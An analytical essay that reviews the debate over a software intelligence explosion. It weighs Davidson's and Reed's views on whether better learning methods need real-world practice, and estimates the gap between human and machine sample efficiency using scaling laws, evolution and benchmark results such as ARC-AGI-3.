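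Davidson is confident that data can improve beyond the ceiling, because setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments around tasks they could not do themselves. The argument is convincing for database programs, because a computer can measure their speed and count their errors. It is less convincing for research plans, whose quality may become clear only after months of experiments. The ceiling would therefore probably matter most for research judgement, where companies are short of data even before parity.

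Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. In many areas, companies already train on data close to the ceiling, and Davidson thinks it plausible that software progress in those areas has not slowed. Data may also get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. In that case, past trends already include the slowdown, and progress might even speed up past the ceiling. Davidson leans towards a distinct jump in difficulty at the ceiling, because extracting knowledge from people seems quite different from creating it.

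### How much slower

Davidson's estimate that slow learning would probably not double the length of the explosion depends on both slowdowns being fairly minor. In one of his illustrations, an explosion that would have taken five months takes seven and a half and still accelerates. He doesn't derive this estimate from a model, so it is best read as an informed guess. The estimate also covers only data, not what Davidson counts as compute problems. Some new algorithms pay off more when companies train larger models on more data, which they could not keep doing with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks this compute problem could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion altogether.

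*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Genewein and colleagues for Google DeepMind, notes that recursive improvement has no historical precedent to which forecasters could fit their models. The report considers how AI might go from human level to a superintelligence more capable than large organisations of people. It describes four routes: more scaling, new algorithmic paradigms, recursive improvement, and large groups of AI agents working together. Progress on one route could speed up the others. But new paradigms are hard to predict and bring their own frictions and bottlenecks. The paradigm tax would be one example. The report leaves open how much these frictions would matter. It also starts from AI that has already reached human level, so it does not address whether today's learning methods will get there.

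### Can poor learners invent good learning?

The view also depends on the automated researchers finding a better learning method. Davidson thinks they could do this in several ways. They might improve the procedure that trains a network from scratch, though he is unsure that this would reach human sample efficiency, since it isn't clear how much that procedure has improved so far. They might extend in-context learning by having a model build up notes in its own internal code instead of words. They might get more out of each real example by generating artificial ones from it. If none of this worked, they could search for entirely new approaches, with many copies working in parallel.

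Readers of Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh site argued over whether such a plan makes sense. One called it circular, because it relies on systems that lack human-like learning to work out how such learning is done. Another replied that if the problem has the same structure for every solver, an inefficient system could find an efficient method through "just an expensive search". The critic thought this assumed too much, and added that evolution produced efficient learners by building a different kind of system rather than by working an inefficient one harder. In the critic's view, making today's models bigger would not produce a different kind of system.

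The reply is right about the logic. A search needs a way to produce candidates and keep the better ones, and it can find something with abilities that the searcher lacks. Natural selection has no understanding of learning and wastes enormous numbers of organisms, yet it produced brains that can learn from a few examples. The critic is right that brains are a different kind of system from their simple ancestors, but evolution arrived at them by searching. Automated researchers could also try different kinds of system instead of only enlarging the one they run on.

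But evolution shows only that such a search can succeed with immense resources. It took hundreds of millions of years and tested each design by letting animals live and die. An AI company in a software intelligence explosion has a fixed number of chips and hopes for results within months.

Unlike evolution, the company could aim directly at efficient learning and measure progress towards it, for example by giving every candidate method the same 1,000 examples of an unfamiliar task and seeing which one learns most. A method might do well only because it suits that task, so Davidson suggests developing methods on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and testing them on very different ones, such as a video game or specialised accounting software. It would still be unclear whether the best methods could also cope with physical work.

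The amount of compute the search needs depends heavily on judgement. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is a real advance and each small test uses one unit of compute. Testing ideas at random would take up to 10,000 units, but a researcher who can reject 99% of the bad ideas without testing them would need only about 100. Some ideas that work in small tests fail at full scale, so poor judgement also leads to more full-scale trials, which use the most compute. This is why the commenter's point to Forethought, that researchers must keep renewing their sense of what is promising, is a stronger objection than circularity. If AI systems renew that sense slowly because they need so many examples, the search is still possible but may need more compute than the company has.

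Human researchers learn efficiently, but in decades of work they have not built a machine that learns as efficiently as they do. So good learning is not enough to find a method for building one quickly. A million automated researchers could help a great deal if human researchers mainly lacked time and numbers, but may help less if they lacked an idea that is very hard to think of. Reed told Transformer that new paradigms are probably where even a very good automated researcher would be weak.

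A company could also put far more compute into the search for a better learning algorithm than into any ordinary task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay for Forethought, James Tillman explains why that has been difficult. Early reasoning models improved as they spent longer on a problem, but only up to about the longest time they had spent on one in training. To use 10²⁴ computer operations productively in the search, a company would have had to train its model on many tasks of that size, at enormous expense. Tillman thinks some newer models can keep improving well beyond the longest time they spent on a problem in training, which would remove the need to train on such large tasks. He says AI companies began to master this only within the last year, and perhaps only in some fields.

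He expects it to work best where a system can recognise small steps forward, as it often can in mathematics or computer security. The search for better learning methods might also have such steps, since a method that needs 5% less data is a measurable improvement that the next attempt can build on. But if Byrnes is right that the large gains come only when someone finds the right method, there may be few small steps to follow, and most of the extra compute would go to testing guesses.

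## The view that better learning methods still need practice in the real world

Many forecasters expect that if automated researchers find a learning method as efficient as a person's, AI will outdo people at every kind of mental work within about a year. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it would take much longer. He thinks that nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practice on, and that for most kinds of work these come only from slow, expensive contact with the real world.

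Reed accepts that AI companies may automate AI research and that superintelligence is possible, but he denies that the first would quickly lead to the second. He doubts that a data centre full of AI geniuses, with little contact with the rest of the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a Fortune 500 company.

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a health service ranks hospitals by how long patients wait before a nurse sees them. A hospital can climb the ranking by putting a nurse at the door to say hello, although nobody gets treated sooner. Reed expects something similar if isolated AI systems use tests to improve their successors. The scores would rise, and to people inside the company this would look like progress toward superintelligence, but much of the gain would disappear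 in the real world.

### Descriptions of work and records of work

Reed thinks AI systems have so far become good at what they have had a chance to practise, rather than building up a single general intelligence. This would explain how a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI companies, says each environment takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if reinforcement learning produced broad ability, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now, though he admits he may be underestimating reinforcement learning. The Mechanize example is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers who look for failures will mostly see the places where a model did not generalise.

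He then argues that the internet holds a great deal of writing about most kinds of work, but little record of the work itself. A book on negotiation offers advice and anecdotes, but rarely a full account of what both sides said, what each of them knew and how the talks ended. A model that could predict every word of a presidential biography would still not have learned how to be president. Software is the main exception. Programs are text, so a model that predicts the next line of a program is already doing part of a programmer's job.

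Reed compares the usual situation to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games of chess. A system trained on thousands of chess columns will learn that commentators like control of the centre, and it may write a good column itself, but its training doesn't reward it for winning. If it played games instead, it would get feedback on whether its moves win or lose. Reed sees the same gap in the tabletop game Dominion, where Anthropic's Claude writes compelling strategy advice but, by his account, isn't a great player.

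He argues that better sample efficiency would not help if there is no relevant data. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing programming data. He thinks most other work is now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

Reed is right that a learner can't extract skill from data that doesn't exist. But a new employee also starts with no record of her own work, and she learns enough on the job to be useful within a few months. An AI system that learned equally well could do the same. It would probably also get more out of the written advice than today's models do, as a person who has read a good chess book improves faster in her first hundred games. So the lack of records shows that AI needs some experience of each kind of work, but not that it needs years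 of it. Whether it takes years depends on whether companies can develop such a good learner without broad experience, and on how quickly they can get it into workplaces.

### Why simulation might fail

An AI company could try to generate the missing experience by having its systems negotiate with copies of themselves or manage simulated restaurants. Reed gives two reasons to doubt that this would work.

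The first is that automated researchers would struggle to tell whether their systems were improving. SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, uses problems from real software projects. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain those projects would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders had accepted. Graders would presumably do worse on political skill or running a business, where people agree less about what a good answer is. Transformer describes the skeptics' worry as a catch-22, in which models can't create realistic practice material for messy situations until they understand those situations, and can't understand them without the material.

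This problem is serious for a company with no outside contact, but designers can correct a simulation with a small amount of real evidence. If simulated customers accept an offer 60% of the time and 200 real ones accept it 35% of the time, the designers know that the simulation is wrong and roughly by how much. They can adjust it and test again. This still takes time, but it doesn't require practising everything in the real world.

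Reed describes his other reason as more speculative. It comes from an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that markets draw on knowledge scattered among huge numbers of people, which no central planner could collect. Suppose an AI system has to determine whether a neighbourhood will pay $18 for a new noodle dish. The residents may not know until they see the menu and the restaurant next door, and there is no answer for the AI to find until they choose.

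Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within about five minutes. He imagines a superintelligence having much the same experience when it first leaves the data centre.

But human business owners can't know the answer in advance either. An AI system could outperform them without perfect foresight if it guessed a little better from past sales and changed the menu a little sooner. The Hayekian argument implies a limit on what anyone can achieve by planning alone, but not that AI would reach that limit at the human level. It does imply that a company would find it hard to confirm that its AI is better than people at business without letting the AI run one.

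### Patel's and Bradley's versions

Reed credits Dwarkesh Patel with an earlier version of the argument and cites him for the claim that a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" is necessary. Patel made a weaker claim in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He wrote that copies of an AI system might produce such an explosion by pooling what they learned on the job, even without a software-only explosion. He presented this as another way to reach superintelligence, but didn't claim it was the only way.

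Later that year, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel went further and predicted that experience on the job would be the main source of improvement beyond human-level AI. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem that a model could easily be taught to solve. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the lab prepares its slides in its own way and it isn't worth building a separate training process for each such judgement. Most jobs, he argued, involve many small judgements that vary between workplaces and even from day to day.

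The example supports Reed's claim that much of the knowledge AI needs is in particular workplaces. But a new colleague could presumably learn to read the slides without years of practice, and so could an AI system that learned as well as a person. Patel also expects the benefits of further deployment to shrink. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. If so, a company that already had an AI system that learned this well could get much of the benefit from a fairly small deployment. Developing such a system would take longer, since Patel thought human-level continual learning might take 5 to 10 years of further progress after the first versions appeared.

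Herbie Bradley, another of Reed's influences, warns against treating AI companies "as a black box separate from the world". Reed also credits him with the suggestion that work may keep changing in response to AI. If a customer service department gives its easy calls to an AI system, for example, its human staff are left with the difficult ones, and recordings from the previous year become a poor guide to the remaining work. This is a better reason to expect a long period of deployment than the lack of records, because a company could fill a gap in the records with one large effort but would have to keep up with changing work continually.

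### Whether a learning method would carry over

In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson replies by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. He does not expect the network that emerges from a software intelligence explosion to be able to do every job, but he expects the learning method behind it to work almost anywhere.

Besides AlphaZero, which mastered both chess and Go, he points to the Transformer and to human learning. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people use it to learn string theory. Natural selection didn't favor an ability to do physics, whereas an AI company could deliberately look for methods that carry over and measure how well they do.

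The examples are good evidence that a method found in one field can work in others, but weaker evidence that it will remain efficient there. AlphaZero could practise each game in a perfect simulation, which Reed says most work lacks. The Transformer can learn to control robots, but according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. Human learning is the most convincing example because people do learn new fields from little data. But our ancestors' brains evolved through contact with many kinds of physical and social problems, and people have designed jobs, textbooks and training courses around what humans can learn. A method developed on programming and video games would start with neither advantage.

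Reed anticipates the suggestion that automated researchers could invent an excellent method of continual learning and then learn everything else after leaving the data centre. He replies that they couldn't tell which method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on, and points out that evolution had such a set.

But an AI company would already have some information about real-world work. Reed himself accepts that AI companies can act as their own customers for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work. Davidson adds that they would have information from paid experts, from businesses already using AI, and from his proposed tests on unfamiliar digital tasks. If a method let an AI learn new accounting software in an afternoon, that would be some evidence that the AI could also learn to run a warehouse. It would be weaker evidence about physical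 skills, since, as Transformer observes, playing a fantasy video game is very different from swinging a sword. Davidson therefore has the better argument that a method found in a data centre would work elsewhere to some extent, but how much real-world experience it would then need is much less certain.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Davidson thinks companies could gather the necessary experience quickly if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which he says would give AI 300 years' worth of experience. The arithmetic is right, and slightly cautious:

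1,000 people × 4/12 of a year ≈ 333 person-years

That is about eight 40-year careers per job. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people, which is a lot to organise but not absurd if AI companies could pay them well.

Whether eight careers are enough depends almost entirely on how well the system learns. Suppose today's methods needed roughly 100,000 to a million times as much experience as a person to learn a job, as they do to learn language from text. At 2,000 working hours a year, 333 years come to about 670,000 hours. A system using today's methods would learn as much in that time as a person learns in 40 minutes to 7 hours. The comparison is crude, because a model that already knows a lot might learn a particular job more efficiently than it learned language. But it shows why Davidson's plan only works if better learning comes first, as he expects.

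The 333 years of recorded work are also split among 1,000 people, none of whom works for longer than four months, so no recording shows a two-year project from beginning to end. The AI could piece together a typical project from people at different stages, much as a biologist can study how oaks grow by looking at trees of different ages. It would have more trouble learning which decision in January caused a failure in March of the next year. Recordings also show only what other people did, so they give the AI no practice of its own. Davidson accepts that skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the only person who has them.

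Reed is much less optimistic about recordings. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to collect enough data to begin. He expects that the first attempt would fail, that the company would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data, and that such delays would add up to several years. Transformer also reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson answers that a system that learned as people do could use messy data. So they disagree more about how the AI would learn than about collecting the data.

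Self-driving cars give some support to both sides. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which development took decades, rather than the hours AlphaZero needed, because safety and practical considerations limited how quickly each version could learn. A better learner would still have to learn safely. But teenagers also have to, and they learn to drive in under 100 hours, which suggests that a good part of the delay came from how inefficiently the cars learned.

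### Companies that keep their data to themselves

Davidson is less sure that everyone would cooperate. A firm's profits may depend on information that its rivals lack, such as an insurer's records of which claims were fraudulent. If the insurer gives those records to an AI company, its competitors may end up using the resulting AI. This is why AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

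The simplest solution would be for the AI company to buy the data. Davidson expects AI to make the data far more valuable to the whole economy than it is to any one firm, so the AI company could offer more than the firm's expected future profits. But some chief executives would rather keep running their own business, and others might hold out for a better price. He illustrates the second problem with three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry and make $1 a year each:

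| Firms that sell their data | Industry profit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | Each firm makes $1 |
| Two | $5 | The firm that held out takes $4, leaving $1 for the other two together |
| All three | $9 | At least one firm gets $3 or less |

No two firms would sell without the third, because their combined income would fall from $2 to $1. If all three agreed to sell, any firm receiving $3 or less could get $4 by pulling out. All three would gain if they could commit to an equal split, but they might not manage to. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

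He has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which the AI learns from a firm's data and works only for that firm. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a similar approach at Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million from investors to build small, specialised models that rely on separate organisations' proprietary data and continue to learn after release. Clark notes that the company has given few technical details, so Noeri isn't yet evidence that the approach works. Exclusive deals would also slow learning, because no AI could use what the others had learned.

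In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that AI companies will subsidise customers who let models learn from their work, and may deny their best models to those who refuse. He also expects competition to push companies to release models earlier. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly on the job, such a delay would mean losing four months of experience. This is a reason to doubt that the isolated data centre in Reed's argument would stay isolated for long, even if its owners were able to wait.

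Davidson also accepts that firms may distrust an AI company's promises, employees may resist being replaced, and the law may restrict the use of customer data. He thinks the legal barriers are fairly weak, because firms already share sensitive data with cloud providers. He expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because rivals will find it hard to refuse AI once one firm in their industry adopts it. He guesses that AI will have learned to do most of the work in competitive industries less than a year after the software intelligence explosion.

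That schedule is demanding. If recording takes four months, companies have eight left to negotiate access, train the systems, fix problems and persuade firms to rely on them. Courts and state schools would also face much less competitive pressure than software companies. A commenter on Forethought's essay agreed that learning methods carry over well, but may have given more weight than Davidson to the difficulty of gathering data and fitting AI into workplaces. More caution on those points seems reasonable.

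AI companies could avoid asking permission by going into business themselves. Reed suggests that Anthropic might build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He points out that progress would still depend on the company's involvement in the real economy, which would take time and a lot of money.

### What Reed's argument would slow down

Reed's essay mainly supports the claim that AI could become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at most other work, rather than the claim that AI research itself would stall. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if Reed is right. It might produce a system that designs neural networks better than any person but is mediocre at managing a hospital.

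His argument mostly doesn't apply to AI research, because AI companies do that research themselves and their systems can measure whether a new training method gives better results for the same compute. Goodhart's law still matters, and Reed's SWE-bench example shows that automatic tests can mislead even in programming. But a company can check a programming test by finding out whether its own engineers would accept the code, and it has no similar check for a test of political skill.

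Reed extended the argument to AI research in his interview with Transformer. The unrecorded experience he described there would be a reason to expect automation to take longer, and the paradigm tax a reason to expect slower progress afterwards. Neither shows that research would stop while its real results were still available to learn from.

Davidson also expects AI's skill at distant tasks to lag during the explosion, so events could fit both his view and Reed's for some time. Davidson expects the gap to close within about a year in competitive industries, while Reed expects closing it to require long and costly deployment throughout the economy.

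Ho and Whitfill complain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. On this question, the most useful experiment would measure how quickly an AI using a new learning method learns an unfamiliar job. Suppose a company develops the method entirely on digital tasks. It then places one AI system and one new employee in a hospital's scheduling office, and counts how many hours each needs to achieve equally good results on the hospital's actual waiting times and cancellations. If the AI needs about as many hours as the employee, and the result holds in several very different jobs, Davidson's one-year guess becomes much more plausible. If it needs thousands of times as many, Reed is probably right that broad deployment has to come first.

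Nobody can run the full experiment until such a method exists, but companies could start measuring the trend now. They could test whether each new model needs less experience than the last to do well at jobs for which they have built no practice environments. A new model that started at the same level as its predecessor and improved faster would be informative evidence. A higher starting level would not be enough, because the developers may have found more data about the job.

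## How far machine learning lags behind human learning

The size of the gap between human and machine learning matters to every side of the dispute. A system that needs ten times as much experience as a person can make up for it by running more copies, but a system that needs a million times as much can compete only where gathering experience takes almost no time or money.

### Counting words and hours

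In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. The arithmetic is correct, since 18 years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times a person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

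Other skills show similar gaps. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post that tries to explain most of them away, gives the example of the strategy game StarCraft II. A person can become competitive in well under a year, whereas the program AlphaStar imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.

Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. He accepts that the teenager also has some 16 years of experience of how objects move, but says that even this total is three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed. The size of the gap depends on which company's data we count. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so the millions of hours that Waymo's cars have logged would be only tens of times more. A thousandfold gap needs about 100 million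 hours, or roughly 3 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, which Tesla's much larger fleet might supply. Counting childhood therefore makes the driving gap much smaller, and perhaps smaller than Patel claims.

Patel's robot example is harder to explain away. Robots still can't do open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations, but a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the arm's motors and joints can't be the main obstacle.

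### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from each example than smaller ones. The human brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, while Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights). Perhaps people learn efficiently only because their brains are bigger. If so, companies could close the gap by building larger models, without a better learning method.

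Patel tests this idea with a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and measured each one's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next token. They then fitted a formula known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test their results:

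L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

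Training takes compute roughly in proportion to N × D, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to make do with 1% less data. The larger model lowers the second term by about a%, and the loss of data raises the third by about b%. At the best split of the budget, the two effects cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times as large as the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to fill the whole of that total without making the loss any worse. Cutting the data by a factor of k multiplies the data term by k^b, which gives

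k^b = 1 + b/a, so k = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With Hoffmann's published values of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, k is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and says different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result.

He is right about that. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, which made the data exponent especially inaccurate. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different collection of text and assumed that a and b were equal. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, changed the formula itself, raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power so that the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. The derivation still works because holding the loss constant still holds that sum constant. The last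 column of the table gives k for each set of constants.

| Fit | a | b | Most that size alone can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, existing set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

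Increasing a model from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion, as many as the brain has connections, would cut the data needed by a factor of four or five under the first three sets of constants. This is less than the maximum saving.

The derivation assumes that developers split their compute between model size and data in the best way for training, which means about 20 tokens per parameter. Many companies instead train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run afterwards, and some use about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Enlarging such a model saves more data, because it has too few parameters for its training data. With both exponents at 0.353, the maximum saving rises from a factor of 7 to about 170. Some of the data in today's training runs is therefore needed only because developers keep models small. But Patel roughly estimates that the largest models use about 20 tokens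 per parameter, and even a factor of 170 is far below 50,000.

None of these numbers is very reliable as a literal forecast, because infinite size is far beyond any model that researchers have tested. Videau and colleagues found that the original formula fits well in the middle of the range but is off by several percent where size and data are most out of proportion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its system's predictions got worse the further they went beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

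An experiment at Stanford gives more direct evidence. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to get the best possible model from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a childhood. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first. Then the models began to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. So at this scale, ordinary training doesn't achieve even the saving that the formula predicts.

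The team then trained models with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls weights back towards zero and discourages memorising. With this change, larger models did steadily better. The team also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than putting the same total number of parameters into one model. They extrapolated both trends to unlimited size and estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than a standard one did with 73 billion.

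These gains came from known techniques that companies had little reason to use while text was plentiful. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute for pre-training quadruples. The results suggest that much of today's inefficiency is a choice, but that the known techniques save only a factor of five or twenty, while closing the gap in Patel's comparison would take a factor of at least 50,000.

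But the Chinchilla law describes how much text a model needs to reach a given prediction loss, not how much it needs to learn a given skill. People don't learn language by minimising that loss, and a small fall in loss might bring a large improvement in some skill, including the skill of learning from a prompt. The law is good evidence that making a model larger won't be enough for it to predict text as well as today's models do after training on only a childhood's worth of words, but it isn't evidence of how much data a model would need to become as capable as a person.

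### Evolution, childhood and the senses

Patel argues that the human genome is too small for evolution to have done the equivalent of pre-training. If it had, a comparison of human and machine learning should include evolution's experience. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, which helps his case, because 3 billion letters of DNA at two bits each come to only about 750 megabytes. Evolution can't have stored anything like a set of trained weights in that space. It could have stored good settings for a learning process and good targets for that process to aim at, and Patel thinks it did.

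If he is right, evolution explains the gap but doesn't narrow it. People would learn efficiently because they inherit an efficient way to learn, which machines lack. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution has optimised, and doubts that any language model's design comes close.

A stronger objection is that adults bring what they learned in childhood to a new task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it is unfair to compare an adult with a network that starts from random weights, because fast learning depends mostly on what the learner already knows. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the clues that people rely on in a simple platform game, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and disguising which surfaces a player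 could stand on. Hiding the main visual clues together raised the time people needed from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved around almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Removing most of the clues barely affected an AI agent on a smaller, related game, because it had never used them.

The experiment shows that prior knowledge gives people at least a tenfold advantage in a game lasting a few minutes. The true advantage is probably larger, because the players still knew about space, objects and cause and effect. But the experiment does not show how people acquired that knowledge from so little experience.

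Byrnes pressed this point in the comments on the post. He agreed that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. But a developer could in principle make a fair comparison by giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then letting it drive for 30 hours. Byrnes argued that no existing program would end up driving as well as a person, because somebody would already have done this if it worked. The post's author saw about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's in-car computers, could match human drivers after two years of varied driving. Two years of non-stop driving is nearly 900 times a teenager's practice, though the program would have no childhood to build on. Nobody has tried it, so both men are guessing. They disagree about whether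 existing programs mainly lack scale or a better method.

Patel also argues that prior knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because a trained model has a great deal of it too, yet still needs a lot of data for each additional skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts to demonstrate a single skill to a model, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. This comparison is much more relevant to AI research, where the systems will already know a lot and will have to keep learning new techniques. But Patel supports it with job listings, and companies may hire so many experts because they want their models to be reliable across thousands of variations, which no single employee has to be.

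Patel estimates that counting everything a child sees, hears and touches would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses 100 times as much data as a person, rather than 50,000 times as much. A reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* instead used an estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ bits over 400 million waking seconds. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, receives about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. By that count, a person has received more than 100 times as much data as the model.

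So the choice of unit can reverse the result. Counting raw bits is surely too generous to machines, because most of what the eye takes in repeats what it saw a moment earlier. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on comparing brains with neural networks, makes this point and adds that fairly small models can learn what images and sounds contain. Patel and Byrnes both point to people born without sight or hearing. Vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data, by Byrnes's recollection, yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who rely on sign language and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. If the quantity of sensory input alone explained human learning, these differences should matter much more than they do.

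Children can also choose what to learn from. A child who doesn't understand a word can ask about it, while a model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* doubts that this explains much of the gap between human and machine learning, because children often choose badly and will watch the same video hundreds of times. That conclusion seems hasty, since a child may rewatch a video when bored or tired and still ask well-aimed questions at other times. Nobody has measured how much such questions help children learn.

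### People are bad at predicting words

Comparing word counts assumes that people and models are learning the same thing. Models learn to predict the next token, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2, a small and now obsolete model from 2019, seems to do this better than people. A person who has learned from 200 million words still seems to be well behind GPT-2 at the pre-training task.

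To support a precise ratio, such as people being a million times as efficient, we would need to know how much data a model needs to match a person on some task. At predicting text, models overtake people long before they have read trillions of tokens. For understanding a story or planning a trip, nobody knows how much of the training data was necessary, because companies keep training after a model matches a person at one task so that it also learns chemistry, Portuguese and tax law. A leading model has learned more facts than any person ever could, and some of those trillions of tokens went toward that breadth.

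The same essay lists narrower comparisons in which networks look roughly as efficient as brains. Some researchers have trained models on about as much text as a child encounters, and others have raised chicks in virtual reality and compared what they could recognise with what a Transformer could. These comparisons are fairer than Patel's totals because both learners get similar experience, but they test only modest abilities. A network that recognises objects as well as a chick does may still be very bad at learning a trade, and research requires the harder kinds of learning.

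### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is the objection that shrinks the gap most. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* judges that models often learn in context about as efficiently as people do. On this view, pre-training is slow because it has to produce a system that can learn quickly afterwards.

In August 2025, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubted that models really learn new ideas from examples in a prompt, since the examples might only remind them of ideas they had already met in training. As evidence, it cited models' continuing struggles with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to find an unfamiliar rule from a couple of examples. That evidence no longer holds, because in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles. The doubt could still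 be right, since a model might solve each puzzle by combining rules it already knows.

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a better test of learning because the system has to gather its own evidence. The test puts the system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve all of the environments. When the test was released in March 2026, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The foundation uses this harness to compare models from different companies.

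Astra's test results seriously weaken any argument made in March that language models can't learn an unfamiliar environment by exploring it. The models' weights stayed frozen during the test, so whatever Astra learned about each environment, it learned in context, from a small amount of experience rather than thousands of years of play.

It is unclear from the scores alone why they rose so fast. The models might have become better at learning in general, or their developers might have trained them on large numbers of similar games. Either would produce high scores, but only better general learning would help much with a new kind of task. The test environments are also small and respond immediately, whereas a researcher may wait weeks for the result of an experiment and then find that it has several plausible explanations. Finally, the test doesn't require a system to remember what it worked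 out days earlier.

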